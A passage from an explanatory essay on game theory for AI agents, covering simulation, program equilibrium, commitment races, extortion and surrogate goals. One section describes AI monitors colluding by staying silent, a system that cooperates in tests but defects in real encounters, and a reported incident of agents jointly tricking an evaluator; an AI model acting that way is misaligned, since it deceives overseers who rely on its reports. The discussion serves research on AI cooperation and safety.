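This harm probably depends on one-sided modelling. If the second player could also predict whether the first would try to get the password, the first would have a reason to become an agent that predictably doesn't, and the project could proceed. The players would also avoid the problem if simulation revealed whether a partner was honest but not what password it chose.

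### Knowing the odds but not the action

In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) ask what happens if the simulator learns only how likely the other player is to take each action. This may happen because an AI agent can draw on randomness that nobody else can predict. In rock-paper-scissors, the simulator might learn that such an agent plays each move a third of the time, which doesn't help in beating it.

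The loss of detail removes the benefit of simulation in the trust game. In the 2024 version, which has slightly different numbers, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend $100,000. If it cooperates, each makes $20,000, and if it cheats, she loses the whole loan. Simulating the robot costs $2,000. If Bob starts with a robot that always cooperates, he can replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, since Alice won't turn down a good investment over a 1% risk. He can keep lowering the figure until she gains nothing on average by lending, which happens at about 83%. Alice would need a robot that cooperates at least 85% of the time to earn back her $2,000, but once she has paid the fee, it no longer affects whether she lends. Bob knows this and goes down to 83%. Alice foresees it, so she never pays for a simulation and doesn't lend, just as if she couldn't simulate the robot.

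Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation can't help in any game where the robot sees Alice's move before choosing its own. Simulation can help if Alice has a good alternative to full trust. In their example, she can also make a safer loan that earns each side $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs her $25,000 if it cheats. If the robot's cooperation rate fell below about 88%, she would switch to the safer loan, which Bob likes less. He therefore keeps the rate at 88%, where the full loan is worth nearly $6,000 to her, enough to cover the cost of simulating.

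They also show that in some games where the simulated agent needs privacy, the players do better if simulation reveals only the probability of each action, not the exact action. For example, a player could learn that its partner picks passwords at random without learning the password. More detailed modelling helps Alice trust a robot but destroys existing trust in the startup example. Both papers prove that deciding whether simulation improves an arbitrary game is computationally hard, so there may be no simple way to tell the two kinds of case apart.

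### When it pays not to know

Free simulation can also harm the player who uses it. Kovařík and colleagues show this with an abstract commitment game, which one can read as a game between an auditor and a firm. The auditor earns a bonus for catching cheats, and an audit burdens even an honest firm. The auditor's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Firm cheats | Firm reports honestly |
|---|---|---|
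| Auditor stays away | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Auditor audits | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the auditor does, the firm gets more by cheating. The auditor knows this and audits, which gives the auditor 2 and the firm 1. If the auditor can simulate the firm for free, the firm can report honestly, confident that the auditor will see this and not audit. The firm then gets 2 and the auditor only 1. The original equilibrium, in which the firm cheats and the auditor audits, still exists when simulation is free, but it doesn't survive small mistakes by the players, and it disappears if someone pays the auditor to simulate.

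The auditor loses because its knowledge lets the firm act as if it had moved first. If the firm could predict the auditor instead, the auditor would audit and keep its payoff of 2. The two payoffs add up to 3 in both cases, so no value is destroyed.

The same advantage for the predictable player can prevent destruction. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In one equilibrium, both choose at random and sometimes crash. If one driver always simulates the other, the simulated driver can go straight and rely on the simulator to swerve. This prevents a crash, although the simulator can no longer win.

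For a similar reason, an attacker can gain from not knowing how a war would go. Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, models an attacker that can threaten a defender before it knows whether a war would be short or long, or which side is stronger. The attacker prefers war to the status quo, and the defender prefers war to conceding, only if the war would be short and their own side is stronger. Neither wants a long war, so an attacker that knew the war would be long would plainly be bluffing if it threatened one. An attacker that doesn't know this might really start the war, so the defender may concede rather than risk it.

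Such an attacker risks a short war that it will lose, but Lindsey shows that the concessions can be worth the risk. The strategy works only if the defender knows that the attacker is ignorant, and if the attacker remains hopeful when the defender resists, even though resistance suggests that the defender is strong.

Lindsey sees this pattern in the 1994 crisis over North Korea's nuclear programme. American officials were sure that North Korea would lose a war but feared that its leaders didn't know it. The crisis ended with an American commitment to supply two reactors worth $4–5 billion, with South Korea and Japan expected to pay much of the cost. But American officials also expected tens of thousands of American casualties in a war, so they had good reason to take North Korea's threat to fight seriously even if they thought it only slightly credible.

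In Lindsey's model, a state has reason to stop investigating after an encouraging report and to continue after a discouraging one. This bias makes war more likely, because the state leaves its hopeful mistakes uncorrected. The more usual view is that a rational state would want to know all it can. Lindsey cites Arena and Wolford's *Arms, Intelligence, and War* (2012), which argues that states would pay possibly large sums for information because it would let them choose a better diplomatic strategy. An AI agent might find selective investigation easier than a government does if it could show its code and records to prove that it hadn't looked further.

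### Learning one's own strength

An agent may know no more about its own strength than its rivals do, but it can often learn more by running private tests. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) studies bargaining in which one side can first spend resources on such tests and the other can't see whether it has.

Suppose A would win a fight with probability 0.6 and lose 0.05 by fighting. B's loss from fighting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.3, and at first not even B knows it. Fighting is worth 0.25 to B on average, so A offers B 0.25, B accepts, and there is no fight. But this offer also gives B the strongest possible incentive to learn its loss. B is indifferent between accepting and fighting, so whatever it learns will determine its choice, and the knowledge is worth 0.0375 to it.

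If testing costs B almost nothing, B always tests itself. A expects this and raises its offer to 0.275, but B still turns out strong enough to refuse 42% of the time. If testing costs just under 0.0375, B tests itself only about 86% of the time, yet fights happen 43% of the time. A has less reason to raise its offer when B may not know its strength, so the offer stays close to 0.25. The fee uses up almost all of what B gains from being able to test itself, while A's average payoff falls from 0.75 to about 0.66. If testing costs any more than 0.0375, B doesn't test and there are no fights. Gibilisco and colleagues prove in general that war is most likely when the cost of learning is moderate.

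They also find that private tests can prevent fighting. When B's strength is very uncertain and fighting does little damage, A may make a low offer that an untested B would refuse. A test may then show B that it is weaker than it thought, so B accepts.

In the numerical example, the outcome would be worse if A could see that B had tested itself but couldn't see the result. A would then offer 0.275 to any B that had run a test, and B would pay up to about 0.05 for the test instead of 0.0375. If A could see the result as well, it could offer exactly what B would get by fighting, so they would never fight and B would have no reason to pay for the test.

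## Theory: agents that can read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one-sided simulation doesn't help, programs that read each other's code before acting can cooperate.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both gain if both open it, but each most prefers to keep their own space closed while the other's is open. The payoffs below fit this description, with A's payoff first.

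| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns each player 1 more whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0 when they could have had 2.

### Cooperating only with a copy

Now suppose each programmer submits a program to make the choice, and each program can read the other's code. Both programmers can submit a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The two copies then cooperate, and each programmer gets 2. If A submits a different program, B's program defects and A gets at most 0. Neither programmer can gain by switching programs, which makes the pair a program equilibrium.

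Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the other tried to punish it. In this game, that minimum is 0. For example, A might always cooperate while B cooperates only two-thirds of the time, which gives A 1 on average and B about 2.33. A still can't gain by switching programs, because B's program would respond by defecting.

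Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program's code makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two companies that wrote equivalent programs separately would almost certainly get 0 each.

### Cooperating on proof

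*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which bases its choice on what the other program will do rather than on how that program is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. No program can exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's logic proves only true statements.

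It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. If each had to simulate the other, they would loop forever, since each simulation would contain another. But FairBot never runs the other program. A practical version checks every proof up to some maximum length and then stops. Two FairBots cooperate if that maximum is large enough, for the following reason:

1. Suppose there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
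2. Each FairBot would then find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate.
3. Therefore, if there is a proof that both cooperate, they really do. This follows from their code alone, whether or not such a proof exists.
4. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 covers exactly this situation. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, the system can also prove the statement. So there is a proof that both cooperate, and both find it.

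The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence, L, that refers to itself: "If L has a proof, both FairBots cooperate." Suppose L has a proof. The system can then also prove that L has a proof, and together these give a proof that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, so both cooperate. This shows that if L has a proof, both cooperate, which is what L states. The argument is therefore a proof of L, so both FairBots do cooperate.

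The result depends on which action requires a proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it sounds more trusting than FairBot, because the same argument now gives a proof of defection. Duclaux and colleagues also settle an open question by showing that FairBot defects against this program while the program cooperates, so FairBot's payoff is 3 and the program's is −1.

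Programs can also simulate each other if they have a way to stop. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a program by Caspar Oesterheld that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. If the probability is 5%, two such programs make about 20 nested calls on average before one call cooperates outright, and every earlier call then cooperates too. A program that always defects against this one gets a payoff of 3 one time in 20, for an average of 0.15, which is far less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider such programs relatively robust because they respond to how the other program behaves, however its code is written.

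### Reading only part of the code

Real agents will often have only partial information about each other. They may know that they come from the same company, or be able to question each other without seeing any code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program it faces. These probabilities depend on the actual opponent but may not identify it.

They use the payoffs above and eight toy programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and FairBot. They vary transparency and caution. Transparency is the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the clues remove. Caution is how sure a program must be, before it cooperates, that it would cooperate with this opponent if it knew the opponent's identity. In one version, programs are easily confused with each other if they act alike, and in the other, if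 their code has a similar structure.

For each combination, Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. With caution at 80%, clues based on behaviour and transparency at 47%, every equilibrium was mutual defection. When transparency rose to 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. The table gives the transparency at which this change occurred for each level of caution.

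| Caution | Clues from behaviour | Clues from code structure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 7% |
| 60% | 29% | 20% |
| 70% | 44% | 37% |
| 80% | 48% | 57% |
| 90% | 66% | 79% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Below these thresholds, populations settled on mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled and cooperated about a fifth of the time. Some programs can cooperate only if they can prove that another program's search will fail, and nobody knows whether such proofs are short enough for them to find. The results above assume that they aren't, and the sharp thresholds partly depend on this assumption. If the proofs are short enough, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at high levels of caution cooperation can also appear at low transparency and disappear again as transparency rises.

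Duclaux and colleagues also prove that transparency makes no new outcomes possible if each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other sees (leaving aside equilibria in which the players choose programs at random). For example, an AI system that can tell tests from real encounters could cooperate in every test and defect in real encounters. Its test results would then give its partner no reason to cooperate.

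Cooperation in these experiments is not necessarily good for people. Some plans for keeping AI systems safe rely on one system to monitor another or argue against it. If each system would gain by reporting the other's misconduct, but both do better when neither reports, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means staying silent. The payoff of 2 that each system gets then comes at the expense of the people relying on the reports. Duclaux and colleagues call this collusion and suggest that designers control what such systems can learn about each other. They mention reports on a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to get information for others. The incident does not show that transparency caused the agents to cooperate.

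### Revealing a secret only to an agent that can't exploit it

The Prisoner's Dilemma involves no private information, but DiGiovanni and Clifton add some. Their main example explains why an agent might refuse to prove its strength even when it can. In the earlier gamble, B was equally likely to be tough or weak, and A demanded 0.90, which led to a fight half the time. Now suppose that B also has a vulnerability in one of two places, and that any inspection of its strength would reveal which. If A strikes the right place, A gains 0.05 and B loses 0.20. If A strikes the wrong place, A loses 0.10, so it won't strike without knowing where the vulnerability is.

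If a tough B allows an inspection, A lowers its demand to 0.65 but then strikes the weak spot, leaving B with 0.15. If B refuses, they fight and B expects 0.35, so a tough B refuses the inspection.

B can do better with a program that reveals its information only if A's program will not strike and will ask for just 0.60 from a tough B or 0.85 from a weak one. If A submits such a program, they never fight, and everyone gains:

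| | Gamble | Conditional disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| A, on average | 0.70 | 0.725 |
| Tough B | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Weak B | 0.10 | 0.15 |

If A submits any other program, B reveals nothing and A must take its original gamble. If B refuses to reveal its type, A demands 0.90. So neither has a reason to depart from the deal.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general version of this result. An agent can expect some minimum payoff, given its own private information, even if the others punish it and hide their information from it. Any feasible outcome that gives every agent at least this minimum is an equilibrium. This includes every such outcome that is efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. The theorem makes several assumptions:

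- The agents start with the same beliefs about what private information each might have.
- They can verify whatever another agent discloses, so nobody can fake it.
- Each can make both its actions and its disclosures depend on the commitments the others have made.
- They can all see the same random signal, in case they need to coordinate on a lottery.

The agents don't need a trusted mediator. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that traders can't verify each other's values. With conditional disclosure, the seller could reveal that the bicycle was worth $40 to them, the buyer could reveal that it was worth $60 to them, and they could trade at $50.

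In the basic version of the theorem, each agent cooperates only with particular commitments, much like a program that checks whether the other program is a copy of itself. DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct a more flexible program based on Oesterheld's. It can be exploited slightly because it sometimes cooperates unconditionally. If it does so 1% of the time, an agent could gain at most about 2% of the game's highest payoff by switching to another program.

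The theorem shows that an efficient equilibrium exists, but agents may not reach it. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even with full transparency. In the bargain between A and B, many deals would prevent fighting. If A's program is written to demand 0.63 from a tough B, and B's program is written to reveal its type only to a program that demands 0.60, they may lose the whole benefit because of a 0.03 difference.

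The simulations by Duclaux and colleagues give some reason for optimism. With full transparency, all 1,000 populations in their main experiment reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. But those programs could only cooperate or defect, so they could not disagree about how to divide the gains.

### Can agents inspect each other in practice?

An agent could show its rival one program and run another. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this and add that showing the real code might reveal the agent's private information. They suggest that agents could keep their strategy and private information in separate modules and show only the strategy. Alternatively, agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what their commitments allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes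 its contents.

The box protects secrets, but it doesn't prove that a copy matches the original or that the original will do what the copies agreed. A smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, could ensure that an agreed payment is made by holding the money in advance. A smart contract that stops an agent from launching a cyberattack would be much harder to make.

Inspection may also take too much computation. FairBot's search for a proof always ends, but Duclaux and colleagues call it computationally impractical, and they proved what their programs would do instead of running them. Even a small burden can undermine cooperation. If inspecting lowers a player's payoff by 0.1, two FairBots get 1.9 each. A could avoid the loss by switching to a program that always cooperates, since B's FairBot would still cooperate with it. But B would then do better by defecting.

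Barasz and colleagues describe a program, PrudentBot, that would remove A's temptation. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects, so it doesn't cooperate with a partner that stops checking. The second proof is harder to find. Duclaux and colleagues show that when PrudentBot can search only for proofs up to a fixed length, it may fail to cooperate even with its own copy, depending on the same open question about proof lengths. Cooperation is still possible in principle when programs' payoffs shrink the longer they compute. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* extends Tennenholtz's theorem to this case.

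A more serious objection is that AI systems may be able to fight before they can inspect each other. An agent can attack a rival's servers without understanding the rival's commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither current AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough for their scheme. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, and agents trained by different developers may be unable to read each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate.

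Agents don't have to be fully readable, however. Two owners could let a short program make the final decision, as Cognizant's system does when it sets a price between a buyer and a seller. This could work now for sales where both sides want a deal. It offers little protection against an agent that would gain more by attacking before anyone agrees to use such a program.

### Committing before looking

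Even perfectly transparent agents can fight over how to divide the gains from avoiding a fight. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, and each can either insist on 0.7 or stay flexible. If both are flexible, they get 0.5 each. If only one insists, the other accepts 0.3. If both insist, they fight and end up with 0.1 each. This is a game of Chicken, where insisting is driving straight.

Agents that can read each other's code can still fight, because reading code doesn't settle who should give way. Suppose A submits a program that fights unless A gets 0.7, and B submits one that fights unless B gets 0.7. The programs will fight even though each reads the other correctly.

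The agents may also want to commit before they read anything. A predicts that if B sees that A has already committed to 0.7, B will accept 0.3, because fighting would leave B only 0.1. B makes the same prediction about A. Each therefore tries to commit first, and if both commit before either can see the other's commitment, they fight. This happens even though each was right that the other would yield to a commitment it saw before making its own.

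In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents that choose only by expected consequences may want to commit as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. Such agents disregard how their options came about. If B is one of them and its best remaining option is to accept 0.3, it accepts, even if A committed early precisely to take advantage of this.

Whether A should commit early depends on the probability *p* that B has already committed without A knowing. If A commits, it expects 0.7(1 − *p*) + 0.1*p*. If A waits and responds to what B has done, it expects 0.5(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p*. Committing is better whenever *p* is below one half. In one equilibrium, each agent commits early half the time, so they fight a quarter of the time and get 0.4 each on average, compared with 0.5 each if both stayed flexible.

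Better modelling can make the race to commit worse. An agent that checks whether its rival has committed will yield if it has, so a rival that can predict this has more reason to commit. The agent may then regret looking. It could threaten to fight anyone who commits early to an unfair share, but this threat is also a commitment, and it works only if the rival learns of it before committing.

It is unclear whether sufficiently intelligent agents would foresee and avoid this danger. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally argued that an agent could resist a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. But two agents that both do this may still commit to incompatible demands. In April 2025 the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now suggests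 only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

A waiting period before commitments become binding would give both agents a chance to notice that their commitments conflict and withdraw, but each might still hold out, hoping the other would withdraw first.

### Making a clash less costly

In 2021 Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a partial remedy, the safe Pareto improvement, for cases where owners have delegated their bargaining to agents. The owners agree in advance to replace some bad outcomes with less harmful ones, while making sure that their agents bargain exactly as they would have without the agreement.

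For example, A and B's owners could agree that if both agents insist on 0.7, an arbitrator will divide the prize evenly and charge each side 0.1. Each owner then gets 0.4 instead of the 0.1 they would get from a fight. The agents must still treat this outcome as worth 0.1, so that they are no more willing to insist than before. If the agents would otherwise have fought a quarter of the time, each owner's average payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.475. The improvement is safe because neither owner can do worse than without the agreement, however the agents bargain.

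If the agents acted on the true value of arbitration, the benefit would disappear. An agent that insisted would get 0.7 against a flexible rival and 0.4 against an insistent one. Either way, this is more than it would get by staying flexible, so both agents would always insist. Each owner would then get 0.4, the same average as before.

Each owner is therefore tempted to tell their own agent the truth while the other owner's agent still fears a clash. To prevent this, the owners need to inspect each other's instructions, so they again face the problem of verification. They also have to agree on the replacement, and each may prefer an arbitrator who favours their side. Surrogate goals apply a similar idea to threats by giving the threatener something harmless to target.

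Small gains in the ability to commit could make conflict worse even if larger gains would reduce it. Suppose that neither A nor B can bind itself, so they back down after a clash and share the prize evenly. If only A learns to make binding commitments, it takes 0.7 of the prize and they still don't fight. If B then learns to do the same, but neither can yet make its commitment depend on the other's, they may fight a quarter of the time. Simple commitments are probably easier to build than conditional ones because they don't require understanding the other agent's code. AI systems may therefore be able to enter a commitment race before they have the tools to avoid one.

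## Theory: threats aimed at what the target values

An agent that can bind itself can use this ability to make threats. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why threats are hard to make believable. A threatener says it will do something it would rather not do if the target refuses its demand. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat only adds to the threatener's losses. The threat therefore works only if the target believes that the threatener might carry it out anyway, perhaps to protect its reputation or because it has left the decision to a program that will.

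Four quantities describe a threat:

- the demand, *d*
- the harm to the target if the threatener goes ahead, *h*
- the cost to the threatener of going ahead, *k*
- the probability that it would go ahead after a refusal, *p*

A target that cares only about its average outcome pays if *d* is less than *p* × *h*. In the earlier example, an attacker demanded 4 from a firm that would lose 10, so the firm should pay if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 40%. Daniel Ellsberg, in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), called this threshold the critical risk. The threatener bears the cost *k* only if the target refuses and the threatener then carries out the threat. If the target refuses with probability *r*, the threat is worth making when (1 − *r*) × *d* is more than *r* × *p* × *k* plus the cost of preparing it.

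### What the threatener gains from knowing its target

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Knowing Bob better would help her choose a more damaging threat. Advertisements in a newspaper his customers don't read would barely hurt him, while spending the $100 on writing to his largest customers might ruin him. Knowing him better would also help her choose what to demand, since she could ask for almost as much as he would give up to avoid the risk of the harm.

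Better knowledge can therefore change how much threats destroy in several ways at once. The total is a product of four factors:

expected destruction = threats made × share refused × share of refused threats carried out × loss from each threat carried out

The loss includes both the harm to the target and the cost to the threatener.

Suppose an attacker can threaten two firms, one of which would lose 10 from an attack and the other 100. The attacker spends 2 on each attack and attacks half of the firms that refuse to pay. The first firm will therefore pay up to 5 and the second up to 50. Each firm also has a 10% chance of refusing any demand, either because it is sure that the attacker is bluffing or because it never pays.

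If the attacker can't tell the firms apart, it does best by demanding 50 from both. The firm with less to lose always refuses, so 55% of threats fail on average. If the attacker can tell them apart, it demands 5 from that firm and 50 from the other, and only 10% fail.

| Cost of preparing a threat | What the attacker knows | Threats | Share refused | Share of those carried out | Average loss from each | Expected destruction |
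|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not which firm is which | 2 | 55% | 50% | 20 | 11.1 |
| 1 | Which firm is which | 2 | 10% | 50% | 57 | 5.7 |
| 1 | Also a way to make the second firm lose 300 | 2 | 10% | 50% | 157 | 15.7 |
| 30 | Not which firm is which | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |
| 30 | Which firm is which | 1 | 10% | 50% | 102 | 5.1 |

When preparing a threat takes few resources, total destruction halves if the attacker learns which firm is which. The attacks that still happen are nearly three times as destructive on average, because they no longer fall mostly on the firm with little to lose. If the attacker also discovers a more damaging attack that requires no more resources, it can demand 150 from the second firm. Firms still refuse only 10% of threats, but total destruction is higher than when the attacker knew nothing.

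When threats are expensive to prepare, an informed attacker makes threats that an ignorant one wouldn't. An ignorant attacker would earn about 22 from each threat, which doesn't cover the 30 it would spend on preparation, so it makes none. An informed attacker ignores the first firm and earns about 45 from threatening the second. Counting preparation as waste too wouldn't change any of these comparisons.

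The firms' ability to model the attacker also matters. Suppose half of all attackers always carry out their threats and the other half never do. A firm that could tell them apart would refuse the bluffers and pay the rest, so firms that weigh the odds would never suffer an attack. But a serious attacker could then demand up to 100 from the second firm instead of 50, and every bluffer would have a reason to start carrying out its threats.

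### Refusing to pay

An attacker may know exactly what a firm values without knowing its disposition, meaning how it responds to threats. If the attacker could recognise the firms that will refuse, it would leave them alone, because it gains nothing by threatening them. In the example, this would end all the destruction. Firms would also have a reason to become known for refusing, and if they all did, extortion would stop. Better modelling of a target's disposition can therefore deter threats, even though better modelling of its values invites them.

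The effect of a policy of never paying depends on how many attackers it deters. Suppose the firm that would lose 100 adopts this policy, and that every attacker would otherwise have threatened it. Without the policy, the firm lost an average of 50 per threat, whether it paid 50 or took an even chance of losing 100. With the policy, it still loses an average of 50 per threat, so it gains if the policy deters anyone at all. But each threat now destroys 51 on average, up from 5.1, because the firm always refuses. The policy therefore reduces destruction only if it deters more than 90% of attackers.

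Some attackers may not have heard of the policy. Others may doubt it, since a firm that is sure to be attacked unless it pays would do better to pay 50 than to lose 100. An attacker may also have committed to carrying out its threat before it learned of the policy. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent advanced AI from causing vast suffering, lists such incompatible commitments among the likely causes of conflict between intelligent agents. A commitment race can end with one agent bound to carry out its threats and the other bound to refuse them, which gives both the outcome they most wanted to avoid.

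A policy of refusal might also provoke attacks. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, argues that refusal makes threateners worse off, so to discourage others from adopting the policy, they may punish agents that do. The punishment would harm what the agent really cares about. Baumann doesn't consider this decisive and thinks refusal may still be valuable. A threatener acting alone would also bear the whole burden of punishing, while other threateners would get most of the benefit.

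An AI system that refuses all threats must be able to recognise them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. One that won't settle for less than $80 looks much like a blackmailer. But a negotiator who holds out for $50 also threatens to leave the other with nothing, and a barista makes a similar threat by refusing to hand over a coffee until the customer pays $3.95. An agent that refused all these demands could hardly trade.

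Under the definition used here, a threat is extortion if the threatener would have no reason to inflict the harm when it could gain nothing by threatening it. The barista is not extorting the customer, because giving away coffee costs money. The definition is harder to apply when an opponent's motives are unclear. A company that says it will enter a rival's market unless the rival sells it a patent may be extorting the rival, or it may have planned to enter anyway. A rival that strictly refuses extortion needs an accurate model of the company to tell the difference.

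### Extortion in repeated games

An agent can extort without announcing a threat. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies that Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012), William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can force a fixed relationship between its own average payoff and its opponent's, whatever the opponent does.

With the payoffs from the previous section, a player that cooperates gives up 1 and the other player gains 3. Suppose A cooperates with probability 60% after a round in which B cooperated, and always defects after a round in which B defected.

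Over many rounds, A then cooperates 60% as often as B. If B cooperates in a share *x* of rounds, A gets 3*x* − 0.6*x* = 2.4*x* per round on average, and B gets 3 × 0.6*x* − *x* = 0.8*x*, so A always gets three times as much as B. B can earn more only by cooperating more, so its best response is to cooperate in every round, which gives it 0.8 and A 2.4. Together they get 3.2, compared with 4 if both always cooperated, so extortion wastes 0.8 per round even when it succeeds.

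A doesn't need to model B's next move, since its rule enforces the same ratio against any opponent. The outcome depends on whether B models A. Press and Dyson consider an opponent that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own payoff, without considering why A behaves as it does. Such an opponent drifts towards full cooperation, and A benefits. An opponent with a theory of mind, which can reason about A's strategy and aims, may see that A is extorting it and stop cooperating until A offers better terms. This lowers B's payoff by 0.8 per round and A's by 2.4. Press and Dyson compare the situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses.

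B's threat to stop cooperating works only if A can notice it and change its rule. If A can't learn, or has bound itself not to, B must choose between 0.8 and nothing. If B won't give in either, both get nothing. Two players that both follow A's rule do just as badly, because they soon fall into mutual defection and stay there.

Later work suggests that extortion does not usually last when many players copy whichever strategies earn the most. Extortioners do badly against each other, so they earn less as they become more common. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze (2013) found that extortionate strategies evolve into less coercive ones. Extortioners that recognised each other could survive by cooperating among themselves and exploiting everyone else. But Adami and Hintze expected this advantage to be short-lived, since other players would evolve ways to defeat the recognition.

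Extortion dies out in large, mixed populations, but Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (2013) found that it persisted in very small ones. Extortioners did particularly well when two separate populations played against each other. The population that adapted more slowly benefited, because the faster one gave in first. In a later experiment by Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski (2014), extortionate computer programs earned more than the people they played against, but less than generous programs did, because people withheld cooperation from the extortionate programs even when this cost them money. A few competing AI systems that rarely change their policies might be more like the small or separate populations than the large, mixed ones.

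### Giving the threatener a harmless target

Surrogate goals are meant to make failed threats harmless without making threats less likely to succeed. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the name a year later. In the example with Alice, Bob could tell his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on negative advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. Bob's agent is still as likely to leave the market, but if it refuses and Alice carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

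Surrogate goals change only one of the four factors, the loss from each threat carried out. In the last row of the table, expected destruction would fall from 5.1 to 0.1, which is the attacker's own wasted effort. The attacker would collect as much as before, so surrogate goals don't help victims who pay, and threateners have no reason to punish anyone who adopts them. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that surrogate goals, unlike offering money to be left alone, don't require Bob to estimate whether Alice would have made a threat.

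This remedy relies on the threatener modelling its target well. If Alice doesn't know about the new goal or doesn't believe in it, she threatens the advertisements as before. The agent might prefer to keep the new goal secret, since revealing it invites threats. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the goal into an AI system from the start. He also thinks that advanced systems might verify the goal by simulating each other.

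Even an informed Alice has no reason to switch threats if the agent cares equally about both harms and inflicting either is equally bad for her. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. But if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal and made the original threat, his agent would respond to it differently than it would have without this change.

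The surrogate should also rarely come up outside threats, or the agent will waste effort on it. Baumann's example is a goal of preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. And the surrogate should be about as easy to threaten as the original goal. If creating the sphere became easier than carrying out the original harm, threats would multiply, and if it became harder, threateners would return to the original.

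Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information as the first of two key obstacles, because usually neither side knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the threatener.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary threat with an equally costly surrogate threat to burn money, and compared how often models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave in to each. Instructing a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Training a model to respond to both kinds of threat alike worked much better, as did a three-step procedure. The model first checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as the ordinary threat it replaces, and finally responds to the rewritten version. Because the model making the final decision never sees that the original threat was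 harmless, that information can't make it less likely to give in.

The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. The models tested are now old, and they could only give in or refuse. The experiment tested only the target's responses, so it doesn't show that a real threatener would switch to the harmless threat.

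As in the arbitration example, targets may demand more once failed bargaining harms them less. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that other agents may refuse to accept surrogate goals and similar schemes if they expect greedier demands. An agent might address this by adopting the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment, so that it has something at stake when it sets its demands. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use such schemes by default, but worries that early mistakes could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war might then leave no humans to approve a surrogate goal.

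### Changing one's own goals

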